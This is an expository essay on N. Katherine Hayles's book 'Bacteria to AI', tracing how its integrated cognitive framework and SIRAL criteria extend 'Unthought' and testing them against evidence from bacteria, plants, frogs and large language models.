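# N. Katherine Hayles's "Bacteria to AI" and its integrated cognitive framework

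## The book and how it revises "Unthought"

In *Bacteria to AI: Human Futures with Our Nonhuman Symbionts* (2025), the American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argues that every living thing, even a single bacterium, has some capacity for cognition, that some computers have it too, and that most of this cognition happens without consciousness. In *N. Katherine Hayles's Bacteria to AI*, a short summary for general readers, Hayles (2025) says the book's main aim is to criticise the belief that humans dominate the planet because of their superior cognition, which she connects with the present environmental crises. In place of this belief she offers the integrated cognitive framework, a scheme for relating human cognition to that of other organisms and of machines. The framework treats each kind of cognition as the product of an *umwelt*, the world that a species builds out of its own senses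 and abilities.

Hayles worked as a research chemist in the 1960s, moved into English departments in the 1970s, and made her name with *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), a history of how people after the Second World War came to imagine information as needing no body. She argued against this idea. In her November retrospective, *My First Book and Where It Led*, Hayles (2025) calls this insistence on embodiment crucial to her later work. If cognition depends on the body that carries it out, then a bat, a tree and a server farm ought to have different kinds of it, and a single scale with humans at the top makes little sense.

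The ten chapters range from cells to AI to politics, though not strictly in that order. Hayles spends the first fifty pages on the framework. The second chapter discusses whether computers can create meanings. The third covers technosymbiosis, her word for the mutual dependence of humans and intelligent machines, and Gaia theory, which treats the Earth and its life as one self-regulating system. Chapter 4 deals with bacteria and with xenobots, tiny living machines that researchers build from frog cells, and chapter 5 with rocks and microbes. Chapters 6 and 7 turn to the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, chapter 8 to three novels about conscious robots, and chapter 9 to collective intelligence. The last chapter, only twenty-one pages long, contrasts what Hayles calls ecological relationality with political liberalism.

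Reviewers had some reservations about how the book is organized. In the British Society for Literature and Science's review, *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, Catherine Bowden remarks that the book doesn't discuss AI in depth until chapter 6, and that the pages on GPT-3 already feel slightly dated. Hayles herself told Jesse Damiani (2025) in April 2025, in *When We Became Posthuman*, that parts of the book were already obsolete. Deena Larsen (2026), in a review of *Bacteria to AI*, admired the book's progression from the micro to the global but found the ending abrupt. It closes with a summary of a Kim Stanley Robinson novel, and she had hoped to learn how all the umwelten fit together.

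### What "Unthought" claimed

Most of the theory behind *Bacteria to AI* comes from *Unthought: The Power of the Cognitive Nonconscious* (2017), published eight years earlier. There, Hayles defined cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". Daniel Punday's review in Electronic Book Review, *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* (2018), quotes the passages that explain this definition. For Hayles, thinking means high-level reasoning that often uses language. Cognition is much broader, and all life forms and many technical systems have some of it.

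Hayles distinguishes cognizers from noncognizers mainly by the verb "interprets". To interpret, a system must select among alternatives, which she says does not require free will. She counts a tree as choosing when it moves its leaves to catch more sun, even though its genes program this behaviour. The tree is therefore a cognizer, as are humans, all other organisms and many technical systems. A glacier is a noncognizer because it cannot choose a shady valley over a sunny plain, and Hayles puts inanimate objects and purely material processes in the same category.

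"Meaning" is the harder word, since most people would say that a tree means nothing by moving its leaves. Hayles answers this in *Unthought Meets the Assemblage Brain* (Hayles and Sampson, 2018), a dialogue with the media theorist Tony Sampson. She borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that an action's meaning lies in its consequences. For living things, the basic consequence is survival. When proteins on a cell's membrane detect an alien bacterium, they set off a process that marks it as foreign and as something to attack. In Hayles's sense, that marking is a meaning for the cell, although the cell doesn't experience it. Anyone who thinks meaning requires somebody who understands will say that she has changed the subject, and in a way she has. She told Sampson that she broadens and redefines the key terms to cover both organisms and computers.

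Hayles did not always include meaning in her definition of cognition. *Cognition Everywhere* (Hayles, 2014) already held that all thinking is cognition but not all cognition is thinking, and it already used the glacier as the counterexample. But its test for cognition was whether a system adapts, evolves and produces complex results from simple rules, as termites do when they build a mound. It said that meaning "has no meaning" for the cognitive nonconscious. Three years later, *Unthought* made meaning part of the definition, which arguably changed her concept of cognition more than anything between *Unthought* and *Bacteria to AI*.

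The other idea carried over from *Unthought* is the cognitive assemblage. Hayles (2019), in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, describes it as a shifting network in which people and technical systems join and leave, information circulates among them, and interpretations and meanings emerge and spread. One of her examples is Los Angeles's Automated Traffic Surveillance and Control system (ATSAC), where algorithms that keep evolving run the traffic signals while drivers come and go. According to Emerj's *How Unconsciousness and Technology Shape Our Chaotic Worlds with Katherine Hayles*, she chose the term because an assemblage holds together, but loosely enough to gain or lose parts.

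An assemblage can also be hard to control. *Unthought* devotes a chapter to high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell within milliseconds. Hayles doubted that regulation could solve the problems this trading causes, because finance is so deeply enmeshed with the algorithms. Punday thought this unnecessarily pessimistic, and pointed out that Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton had both proposed a tax in 2016 that would have reduced such trading.

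### Three layers of human cognition

Hayles's case for cognition without consciousness starts with human cognition, which she draws as a pyramid in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a May 2025 essay that she elsewhere lists as "Modes of Cognition". Conscious thinking is at the top. It is slow and has low bandwidth, but it is the best of the three at solving new problems. Implicit cognition, in the middle, runs practised skills such as cycling or driving. Nonconscious cognition is the base. It recognises patterns very fast but copes poorly with novelty, and it makes someone out walking avoid a snake before they know it is there. By the figures Hayles cites, consciousness needs about 500 milliseconds from the onset of a sensation, while implicit cognition acts within 200.

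The half-second figure comes from experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. Hayles acknowledged in the 2014 essay that the philosopher Daniel Dennett faults their design, but Dennett also accepts that consciousness lags behind perception by several hundred milliseconds, which is enough for her argument.

Hayles supports the split between conscious and implicit cognition with an experiment by Scott Albert, John Krakauer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Participants used a joystick to move a cursor towards a dot, but the experimenters had rotated the cursor's path by 20, 40 or 60 degrees, so pushing up no longer moved it straight up. Implicit learning levelled off at the same point whatever the rotation. Explicit, deliberate learning took longer as the rotation grew, and the more explicit learning there was, the longer implicit learning took to settle. The researchers concluded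 that the two compete for the same error signal. The evidence for the bottom layer comes from people who looked at noisy images containing faint hidden patterns. They could not describe the patterns, yet their response times showed that they had learned to anticipate them.

This is good evidence that people do a lot of cognitive work without awareness, but weaker evidence for any claim about bacteria, since every participant had a brain.

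Hayles also describes nonconscious cognition as a filter that processes the flood of incoming signals first and forwards some of them to consciousness. Whatever consciousness ignores fades within about half a second. Consciousness also edits the world into a coherent story. In Love & Philosophy's *Rethinking Cognition*, a podcast interview, she illustrates this with the well-known video in which someone in a gorilla suit walks through a basketball game and about half of the viewers, busy counting bounces, never notice. She concludes that nonconscious cognition stays closer to what is happening. The video supports only part of that conclusion, because it shows that consciousness leaves things out, but viewers' reports cannot establish whether the gorilla registered at some lower level.

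Nonconscious cognition differs from Freud's unconscious. As Hayles reads Freud, the unconscious consists of material that consciousness has repressed, so consciousness has to come first. Nonconscious cognition evolved before consciousness and was never conscious.

The distinction between the two lower layers is much less consistent. In the April 2025 interview with Damiani, Hayles's examples of nonconscious cognition are sitting in a chair and bringing a fork to the mouth, the same sort of motor skills that the May essay assigns to implicit cognition. The podcast attributes the 200 milliseconds to nonconscious processing. The November retrospective treats the two as the same thing, with "implicit" as the later name. The May essay cites *Unthought* for the pyramid, but the psychologist Maura Pilotti, in her review of *Unthought*, identifies a different set of three layers: modes of awareness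 (conscious and unconscious together), nonconscious cognition, and material processes, with no separate layer for implicit cognition.

Merging the two layers may make little difference to human psychology, but it matters more when the theory extends beyond humans. Hayles's implicit skills are mostly ones that a person first learns and then performs by habit, as an athlete does in training. A plant has no conscious practice to automate, so if it shares anything with people, that should be the bottom layer. Once the layers are merged, it is no longer clear which human ability the plant is supposed to resemble.

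### What the new book keeps, extends and changes

Hayles presents the two books as consecutive steps. She told Damiani that *Unthought* showed that conscious cognition is only a small part of human cognition, and that *Bacteria to AI* then examines how human cognition relates to the nonhuman and artificial kinds. The new book keeps the separation of cognition from consciousness intact. It also seems to keep the definition of cognition, which the May 2025 essay still quotes word for word.

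*Unthought* had already attributed cognition to every life form (pages 14 and 30), although this claim is usually listed among the novelties of *Bacteria to AI*. The publisher's description of Hayles (2017), *Unthought*, mentions single-celled organisms and plants, and Hayles repeated the point to Sampson in 2018. The sentence Larsen quotes from page 212 of the new book, that "all biological life forms have cognitive capabilities", makes the same claim. In the retrospective, Hayles names *Bacteria to AI* as the book in which she makes it, but she does not say that she made it there first, and she closes by warning that such accounts make a career seem more coherent than it was.

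*Bacteria to AI* (2025) gives other organisms more room than *Unthought* did. The first half of *Unthought* is about the cognitive nonconscious and the costs of consciousness, and the second half opens with the chapter *Cognitive Assemblages*, on technical agency and human interactions. Only the first chapter's title, "Humans and Others", alludes to other species. The new book treats bacteria as partners. Hayles describes gene editing, for example, as the joint work of scientists and the microbes whose defence against viruses the scientists adapted. She also widens the idea of a cognitive assemblage. Her 2019 definition mentions human and technical actors, while the 2025 summary joins people to "both nonhuman organisms and intelligent machines".

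Umwelten and symbiosis moved from the edge of the theory to its centre. In 2018 Hayles told Sampson she was "experimenting" with the overlapping umwelten of humans and computers, and by 2025 the concept organised the whole framework. Her 2019 essay on electronic literature described technosymbiosis before she used the term. It imagines every computer on Earth failing overnight. Supply lines, power grids and water plants then fail too, and Hayles thinks that perhaps the majority of people alive would die. The term appears later, in the book's chapter 2, which reuses the title of Hayles (2019), *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, but changes the subtitle from "A Cyber/Bio/Semiotic Perspective" to "A Technosymbiotic Perspective".

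The most obvious addition is large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language. The machines in *Unthought* were mostly drones, trading algorithms and voice assistants, and none of them wrote prose that a literary critic might want to interpret.

The ecological argument is new as a main purpose, though Hayles had begun to develop it in 2014. She then traced human self-importance to consciousness itself, which puts a self at the centre of every scene and partly blinds people to the systems around them, with results that include climate change. In 2025 she traces it to a belief in superior cognition, which a book has a better chance of changing than consciousness. The intended audience also seems to have grown. *Unthought* ends with recommendations to humanities scholars about what their disciplines should become, while *Bacteria to AI* ends with politics.

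So "extends" fits most of this better than "revises". The clearest revision came in the May 2025 essay, where Hayles set out to make the 2017 definition more precise with five criteria: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning (SIRAL). The retrospective credits the criteria to that essay, which cites *Bacteria to AI* on several other points but not for these. The criteria narrow the concept. In 2017 a tree could qualify by carrying out a genetic program. The essay rules out inflexible adaptations, along with devices that run on automatic feedback alone, so a tree now qualifies only if it can learn.

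## How the framework identifies cognition in living things

Because SIRAL requires learning, experiments now bear on Hayles's claim that all life is cognitive. She starts from the umwelt, a term from the German biologist Jakob von Uexküll, and draws on the science writer Ed Yong for examples of how widely umwelten differ. Insects see ultraviolet light, which guides them onto flowers. Treehoppers communicate through vibrations in the surfaces they stand on, and bogong moths navigate by magnetic fields. Umwelten can overlap, as when a dog and its owner both see a rabbit, but no two species have exactly the same one.

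From this Hayles concludes that no species, including humans, sees the world objectively. In the retrospective, she traces the idea to her 1991 position, constrained constructivism. On this view, nobody can step outside human experience to check whether a scientific model of reality is correct, but people can check whether it is consistent with that experience and reject it if it isn't, as they did with the Earth-centred model of the solar system. Hayles therefore doesn't think all models are equally good, but she does hold that the laws of nature belong to our experience of reality and not to reality itself. This is a much bigger claim than that species have different senses.

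Hayles's own examples fit this claim a little awkwardly. People know that insects see ultraviolet, though they cannot see it themselves, so human knowledge evidently extends beyond the human senses. Hayles would reply that human brains still have to make sense of whatever instruments detect. She also relies on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's point that someone could learn everything about a bat's sonar without finding out what it is like to live by it. Her framework needs only the modest version of the claim, that each species can respond only to the differences it can detect, so its cognition has to be judged by what it does with those.

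### The five criteria

Sensing is the easiest of the SIRAL criteria to meet. The organism must receive information from its surroundings, and even a bacterium has to do that to stay alive.

Interpreting means selecting, as it did in *Unthought*, and Hayles now stresses that an interpretation can be wrong. In her 2019 essay on computers and meaning, she mentions a predator that chases a bird with an apparently broken wing. The bird lures it away from the nest and then flies off, and the predator discovers its mistake. A bacterium can likewise swim towards food that turns out to be a toxin. Where only one outcome is possible, Hayles sees a causal chain with nothing to interpret. Much of this interpretation happens before anything reaches a brain. She cites a classic study of frog vision by Lettvin and colleagues, who found that the eye sends the brain information it has already organized, rather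 than a copy of the light falling on it.

The response must also be flexible, which separates cognition from adaptation, the automatic responses that evolution has built in. Hayles warns that some adaptations may be more flexible than they look. Biologists had assumed that tree frog eggs hatch on a fixed schedule, until Karen Warkentin bumped into a clutch in Costa Rica and saw a few embryos hatch immediately. She and her colleagues then caged eggs with cat-eyed snakes, and embryos hatched early when the snakes attacked, some of them from inside a snake's mouth. Hayles calls this cognition at work. But the observation doesn't rule out that evolution built in a rule such as "hatch if shaken".

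Anticipating means preparing for what has not happened yet. The Cornish mallow turns its leaves towards where the sun will rise, and keeps doing so for a few days without sunlight. Single cells can do something similar. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes cyanobacteria that photosynthesise by day and, just before dark, start making the enzyme they need to fix nitrogen. An internal clock drives the change. An organism can therefore anticipate through an inherited mechanism, without having learned anything.

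Learning, the last criterion, requires an organism to change its behaviour because of its previous experiences. It is the hardest of the five for simple organisms to meet, and most of the disagreement about Hayles's evidence concerns it.

### How behaviour becomes a sign

Hayles adds biosemiotics to Dewey's idea of consequences to argue that a plant's behaviour can mean something. Biosemiotics is the study of signs in living things, including those without language. It builds on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided signification into three parts: the sign itself (which he called the "representamen"), the object it stands for, and the interpretant, which is the response that connects them and does not have to be a thought.

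Hayles's main example is a deciduous tree in autumn. In the 2019 essay, the falling temperature is the sign, the tree's withdrawal of sap from its branches is the interpretant, and winter is the object. The loss of sap makes the leaves fragile, and they drop. Winter hasn't arrived yet, but it helps explain the tree's behavior because cold autumns reliably came before winters throughout the species' evolution. Hayles says the tree has no concept of winter.

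In the 2025 essay, the leaf drop is instead the sign, and the interpretant is the processing that links it to the drop in temperature. The tree now produces a sign, whereas in the 2019 version it reads one. In another of Hayles's examples, a predator sees a porcupine's raised quills and may back off, but she names no such audience for the leaves. The 2019 version therefore seems better, since it only requires the tree to respond to something.

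The leaf drop is not cognitive by the SIRAL test in either version, because a tree that sheds its leaves on an inherited cue anticipates winter but has not learned to do so. If the leaf drop is a case of meaning, then meaning is more widespread than cognition.

### The bacterium's reference frame

Hayles takes a second argument, about bacteria, from Chris Fields and Michael Levin's *How Do Living Systems Create Meaning?* (2020). They hold that the world does not come already divided into objects. An organism's internal workings determine which objects it can pick out from the background. Its environment determines whether picking them out is useful, and evolution removes the distinctions that aren't.

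Fields and Levin's test case is the gut bacterium *E. coli* following a chemical gradient towards food or away from a toxin (chemotaxis). To tell "more" from "less", the cell needs something to compare against, which they call an internal reference frame. Maintaining one takes energy, which the cell draws from its surroundings and partly returns as waste heat. A cell would waste energy by detecting differences it couldn't act on. Fields and Levin conclude that an organism detects only differences it can act on, and that those differences are meaningful to it. Hayles accepts this for bacteria but doubts that it holds for mammals, since cats and cows investigate many things that are of no use to them.

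The comparison has a known physical basis. *E. coli* swims straight while most of its flagella, the filaments that propel it, turn counterclockwise. When most of them turn clockwise, it stops and changes direction, as *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* explains. The cell samples the nutrient concentration as it swims. According to *Rate thresholds in cell signaling have functional and phenotypic consequences*, a sudden dose of nutrient changes the cell's behaviour at once, but the behaviour returns to what it was within a few seconds. Two enzymes cause this return by adding and removing small chemical tags on the receptors. The tags act as a record of the last few seconds, so they are the obvious candidate for the reference frame.

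A reference frame can't be enough for cognition, though, because a thermostat has one too in its set temperature. Unlike a thermostat, which isn't harmed if the room is too hot or cold, a bacterium may starve if it misreads its gradient.

### What the E. coli experiment found

Hayles's evidence for anticipation in bacteria is an experiment from Yitzhak Pilpel's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. In her account, the researchers gave *E. coli* the sugar lactose and then another sugar, maltose, and after several generations the bacteria had evolved to activate their maltose genes when they detected lactose. This is backwards, as *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) reports that the bacteria lost this response in the laboratory.

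Ordinary *E. coli* already prepare for maltose when they encounter lactose. In a mammal's gut, they meet lactose first and maltose about three hours later. *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (Mitchell 2009), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, reports that lactose switched on the maltose genes to about 37% of their full level on average, while maltose had no effect on the lactose genes. Bacteria exposed to lactose beforehand also grew better on maltose. Exposure to other sugars gave them no such advantage, and exposure to maltose did not help them grow on lactose.

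The researchers then examined three lines of bacteria that had grown for 500 generations on lactose without maltose. In all three, the maltose genes responded much less to lactose, though they still responded to maltose. Mitchell also tried to create a new association by repeatedly giving *E. coli* maltose and then a heat shock, but there was no sign of one after three months.

Hayles concedes that the response works through genetics and so counts as an adaptation, not as fully cognitive behaviour. But she adds that the boundary between adaptation and learning may be less clear than people thought, since bacteria need only a few generations to incorporate learning. The experiment gives her little support, because the bacteria lost an association over 500 generations and gained none. No individual bacterium learned that maltose follows lactose. In the Weizmann Institute's *Bacteria can plan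 ahead* (2009), Pilpel says that evolution over many generations takes the place of conditioned learning. Zimmer (2009) explains in *Microcosm Week* that Pavlov's dogs changed the connections in their own brains, whereas in *E. coli* mutations arose and natural selection favoured some of them.

Elsewhere in the essay, Hayles describes an organism's model of the world as what it has learned "either as an individual or through evolutionary time as a species". By that standard, *E. coli* has learned about maltose. But every inherited adaptation would then count as something a species has learned, and there would be no distinction between adaptation and cognition.

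The anticipation seems to be real but inconsistent. In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) tested seven nutrients found at different points along the gut, and 67% of the anticipatory responses they expected showed up in the bacteria's gene activity. Galactose was an exception, because it also comes before maltose but shuts the maltose genes down. The researchers produced mutants that did prepare for maltose on meeting galactose, and these were 12% to 20% less fit than the ordinary strain. Bacteria seem to anticipate only where it benefits them, as the Weizmann team's model of benefits and drawbacks would predict.

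### Can a single bacterium learn?

Chemotaxis may count as learning. The chemical tags make a cell's response to a given concentration depend on what it met a few seconds earlier, so its behaviour changes because of previous experience, which is enough to meet Hayles's wording. But the tags work by automatic feedback, and she excludes devices that run on automatic feedback alone. One could reply that a cell is much more than a single feedback loop. Bich and Bechtel (2022), in *Control Mechanisms*, argue that *E. coli* acts flexibly because some of its mechanisms control others and can themselves be controlled. That is a good argument for flexibility, but a memory lasting a few seconds is still a very limited form of learning.

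CRISPR, the bacterial defence behind gene editing, is a stronger candidate. When a virus attacks, the bacterium copies some of the virus's DNA into its own and later uses the copy to recognise and destroy the same virus. Larsen, citing page 104 of *Bacteria to AI*, compares the stored sequences to a "most wanted" database. According to the British Society for Literature and Science review, Hayles takes CRISPR as evidence that microorganisms derive meaning from their environment and act on it. Hayles had already called bacteria "our cognitive collaborators" in the subtitle of *Microbiomimesis* (2021).

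CRISPR is arguably better evidence for Hayles's claim about learning than for her claim about meaning. A bacterium that survives an infection responds differently to the next one because of what happened to that individual cell. The sugar experiment showed no such effect. The cell's descendants also inherit the record of the infection, which does blur the boundary between learning and adaptation. However, many bacteria have no CRISPR system, so it cannot support a claim about all bacteria.

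Bacteria might also learn in ways that nobody has yet observed. *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure* (Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov, 2021) uses a model to show that a small extension of a common metabolic circuit would let a cell learn the pattern of changes in its environment without relying on evolution. The model does not establish whether real bacteria use the circuit this way.

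Xenobots provide weaker evidence of cognition. Levin and his collaborators make them from frog skin cells, whose hair-like cilia normally spread mucus over the frog. Once separated from the frog, the cells use their cilia to swim and can travel down a curved tube filled with liquid. Hayles and Levin take this as evidence of cognition in cells. The cells are impressively flexible, because frog skin didn't evolve to swim through tubes, but these behaviours don't demonstrate anticipation or learning.

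### Plants and the brainless frog

The best evidence for learning without neurons comes from Monica Gagliano's experiments on *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, which folds its leaves when disturbed. Gagliano's team at the University of Western Australia repeatedly dropped plants without harming them. The plants folded their leaves at first, then stopped. The team had correctly predicted that plants in dim light would stop sooner, because folding deprives them of light they can't spare. The dim-light plants also retained the change longer, and still kept their leaves open when dropped again after a month undisturbed in bright light. Simple exhaustion is an unlikely explanation, because tired plants should have recovered within that month. Natural selection cannot explain the result, because the change occurred within individual plants.

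Gagliano's pea experiment tested for a more demanding ability, associating one stimulus with another. For three days the team grew young peas in Y-shaped mazes with a fan and a light at the top. The peas grew towards the light, and when the team then used the fan alone, it affected which way the trained plants grew. Untrained plants showed no preference. Markel could not reproduce the result in 2020. Gagliano and her colleagues replied that Markel had used different lighting, so the light no longer worked as the training stimulus. Hayles reports this exchange in a note and appears to accept the reply. If Gagliano and her colleagues are right, Markel's study wasn't a fair test and doesn't refute the finding, but someone else still needs to reproduce it.

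Hayles relies too heavily on Suzanne Simard's work on the "wood wide web", the fungal threads that link the roots of forest trees. Simard credits these networks with communication, learning and memory, partly because their layout resembles that of neural networks. But power grids can have a similar layout, and nobody credits them with memory. Hayles is also less cautious than Simard about whether the fungal links send resources to seedlings. Simard writes only that the signals "are thought to" do this. If trees do exchange resources and warnings, that would show signalling, but learning would need separate evidence of the kind Gagliano looked for. It would also remain unclear whether the tree, the fungus or the forest was learning.

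Hayles gives one example of a living animal that fails her test for cognition. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed the brains of frogs and put filter paper soaked in acetic acid on their bellies. The frogs wiped at the spot with one leg and, when he cut that leg off, with the other. Hayles grants that they sensed and interpreted the acid, but finds no flexibility, anticipation or learning. She doesn't conclude that cognition requires a brain, because frogs evolved to think with neurons and lose the ability without them, while plants never depended on neurons.

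The table applies the criteria to Pflüger's frog, *E. coli*, *Mimosa*, and a thermostat, which is typical of the feedback devices that Hayles excludes.

| | Senses | Interprets | Responds flexibly | Anticipates | Learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, temperature | No, it has no options | No | No | No |
| *E. coli* | Yes, chemicals | Yes, and can mistake a toxin for food | Yes, within limits | Yes, by inherited wiring | Doubtful: a memory of seconds in chemotaxis |
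| *Mimosa* | Yes, being dropped | Yes, it comes to treat the drop as harmless | Yes, it stops folding its leaves | Arguably, if open leaves "expect" no harm | Yes, for at least a month |
| Brainless frog | Yes, acid | Yes, according to Hayles | Hayles says no, but it switches legs | No | No evidence that it does |

The frog's failure on flexibility is hard to accept. Reaching the same spot with a different leg is at least as flexible as anything *E. coli* does when it swims, so either both should pass or both should fail.

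### Why rocks are excluded

Hayles does not count rocks as cognitive because they cannot choose, the same reason she gives for excluding the glacier in *Unthought*. In *Episode 649* of the unSILOed Podcast, she calls physical processes "agents" and reserves "actors" for cognitive systems.

Her 2019 essay gives a deeper reason, which she takes from the biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon. He distinguishes three kinds of process by what happens to constraints, the limits on what a system can do. In the simplest kind, constraints disappear, as when cream spreads through coffee. In the second, order forms by itself, as in the great storm on Jupiter, but the system does nothing to preserve it. The third kind occurs in living things, which use energy to preserve the constraints that keep them going, such as a cell's membrane. Their processes are therefore directed towards an end, survival.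 Poledna (2025) likewise argues, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, that life differs from nonliving matter in its form of organization, not in having a special substance.

Hayles's view is not panpsychic, though the journal's introduction to Larsen's review uses that word. Panpsychists hold that mind, usually in the sense of consciousness, is a basic feature of all matter. Hayles holds that rocks lack cognition, and she doesn't attribute consciousness to most of the organisms she calls cognitive.

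Still, Deacon's boundary and the SIRAL boundary are in different places. Every bacterium maintains itself, so every bacterium is on the living side of Deacon's boundary, but SIRAL also requires learning, and an organism could in principle survive on inherited responses alone. Hayles could treat cognition as a continuum, as her phrase "minimally cognitive" already suggests. A bacterium that senses, interprets and anticipates would then have some cognition even if it never learned anything. But she writes in her essay that behaviour must meet all five criteria to be cognitive. Unless someone shows that every organism can learn, she will have to relax that requirement or stop claiming that all organisms are cognitive.

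## Whether computers and language models count as cognitive

Hayles draws on Terrence Deacon's account of constraints to exclude rocks from cognition, but Deacon uses it to exclude computers as well. Living things generate their own constraints, whereas a computer, he argues, only passes on constraints that people imposed on it, making it a conduit through which programmers express themselves. Wendy Wheeler, another writer on biosemiotics, adds that no machine has a feeling body or any choice about its inputs. Hayles answered both in her 2019 essay on computers and meaning.

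Hayles calls their mistake "biologism" because they require machines to meet the conditions that life needed to begin. Computers don't have to maintain themselves, because they evolve through their partnership with humans. Design and purpose replace survival and reproduction, which Hayles calls the First Great Inversion. The Second Great Inversion concerns the order of development. Organisms faced unpredictable surroundings from the start and reached symbolic abstraction only much later, in humans, whereas computers begin with symbolic logic and have to develop flexibility afterward.

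Dependence on others seems a poor reason to deny cognition, since someone on a ventilator can still think. Another possible objection concerns whose purposes a computer serves. In biosemiotics, a drop in temperature means something to a tree because the tree benefits from responding to it. A correct calculation benefits the user but makes no difference to the computer. Hayles bases meaning on purpose instead of benefit, but a computer's purpose is mostly its designer's. She can answer that humans and computers form a cognitive assemblage, but an assemblage could be cognitive even if some of its parts are not.

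Deacon also says that a finished computation produces only rearranged matter and energy. Hayles replies that doing the same work by hand would arguably occupy all 7.4 billion people then alive. This shows that computers are enormously useful, but it doesn't show that they interpret anything, since cranes also do the work of many people without interpreting anything.

Alexander (2019), in *Siri Fails the Turing Test*, makes a biosemiotic case against computers that relies less on autonomy. She argues that computers use codes without context, while cells use signs in context. A code has a fixed meaning, but a cell may accept a substitute for a familiar molecule if the two are similar enough. This contrast holds for a lookup table but much less for an LLM, which represents the same word differently in different sentences. Her title is also out of date, since Larsen, citing page 167 of Hayles's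 book, reports that AI has far surpassed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Alexander also argues that cellular processes restart themselves while programs usually wait for a command, and this still applies to a chatbot, which waits for a prompt.

### What a computer's umwelt contains

John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that computers understand nothing. In it, a man who knows no Chinese uses a rule book to answer messages in Chinese, and the people outside the room think he understands them. Hayles objects that putting a man in the room makes human understanding the standard. She asks instead what information exists anywhere in the whole system. For example, she can wake at 5 a.m. without an alarm, so some part of her body must be keeping time even though she doesn't consciously know the hour.

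By the same reasoning, a computer has information about its clock, its layers of code, the next step in an algorithm and perhaps a virus. For Hayles, its umwelt consists of the functions, architectures and procedures that let it achieve its purposes. Sensors widen this umwelt, as in her example of a robotic system for docking with a satellite. The system estimates the satellite's position, builds a description of the scene, and makes a plan that it can change if something unexpected happens.

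Interpretation is harder to find in a computer, because a logic gate gives the same output for the same inputs unless voltages drift or a cosmic ray flips a bit, and Hayles concedes that these errors aren't choices. She does find choice in programs that feed their outputs back in as inputs or use random values.

Hayles sometimes sets a very low standard for cognition. Her essay on electronic literature discusses *Taroko Gorge*, a program by the poet Nick Montfort that puts randomly chosen words into lines about a landscape. She grants that the program understands none of the words, but says the computer has beliefs, desires and intentions, such as the belief that the screen will respond to its commands. By that standard, a thermostat also believes that the boiler will respond. Her later SIRAL criteria are stricter.

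### The five criteria applied to language models

In her May 2025 essay *Modes of Cognition*, Hayles concludes that LLMs meet the "(modified)" SIRAL criteria. She changes some of the five criteria much more than others.

Sensing changes the most when the framework is applied to LLMs. An LLM can't sense the server farm it runs on. According to Hayles, it senses a "conceptual environment", the representations it has built from billions of human texts. This is odd because an organism senses something outside itself, and these representations are inside the model. The prompt is a better candidate for what an LLM senses, since it comes from outside and changes what the model does.

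The idea of interpreting needs little modification to fit a language model. The model selects among possible continuations and can be wrong, as when it invents references for a legal brief.

As evidence of flexible response, Hayles points out that an LLM's answers vary with context and also when someone repeats the same prompt. Only the variation with context supports her claim. Answers to a repeated prompt differ largely because the next word is drawn at random from the likely ones, and a slot machine's results also vary at random.

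Hayles's evidence for anticipation is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. LLMs can predict how someone will react after a friend has moved the glasses they left behind. In *Inside the Mind of an AI* (2022), an essay that shares its title with the book's chapter 6, Hayles cites a conversation with Google's LaMDA about a girl who gives a boy a dandelion. He crushes it, and LaMDA suggests that she may feel slighted. Models are trained on many stories like this, so it is hard to tell from such tests whether they are anticipating or recalling. Evidence from inside a model is stronger. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, had candidate rhymes active before it began the second line. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line with a different ending.

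The other big modification concerns learning. An organism learns while it lives, whereas an LLM does most of its learning in training, before anyone uses it. Hayles treats training as the model's experience, which is reasonable because training changes that particular network rather than a lineage of ancestors. After training, the network's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) normally stay fixed. The model can still pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, but it loses what it picked up when the session ends. *E. coli*'s chemical memory is also temporary, though it lasts only seconds and holds far less.

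The modified criteria still exclude rocks, thermostats, pocket calculators and Montfort's poem generator, which never learns. But an ordinary spam filter meets them. It takes in messages, classifies them with occasional mistakes, responds differently to different contents, predicts which messages the user won't want, and learns from corrections. Hayles could accept this, because she thinks cognition comes in degrees, but her boundary for machines would then fall roughly between software that learns from data and software that doesn't. LLMs would also meet the criteria more clearly than most bacteria do, because nobody has shown that every bacterium learns.

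Hayles goes further and suggests that AI may be part of life. She borrows Sara Walker's definition of life as everything that only evolution and selection can produce, which would seem to include manufactured objects such as teaspoons. She doesn't need this step to count AI as cognitive, because she argued in 2019 that a machine can be cognitive without being alive.

### From correlations to meaning

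An LLM breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, turns the results into weights, and adds up those tokens' values after multiplying each by its weight. In "the big red dog", this can add information from "big" and "red" to the vector for "dog".

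Hayles gets two details of attention wrong, though neither affects her argument. She says the value comes from the products of queries and keys, but the model computes it separately. She also says GPT-3 has 99 attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives 96 heads in each of 96 layers, or 9,216 in total.

That argument moves from correlation to analogy to inference. Words that occur in similar settings end up near one another in the model's vector space, and the relations between them form patterns. "King" relates to "queen" as "man" does to "woman", and "cat" relates to "kitten" as "adult" does to "child". Hayles thinks that these patterns combine into larger networks about kinship, social rank or government, from which the model draws conclusions that aren't in its training texts. In the 2022 essay, she cites Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who was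 surprised that GPT-3 could write computer code that wasn't in its training data.

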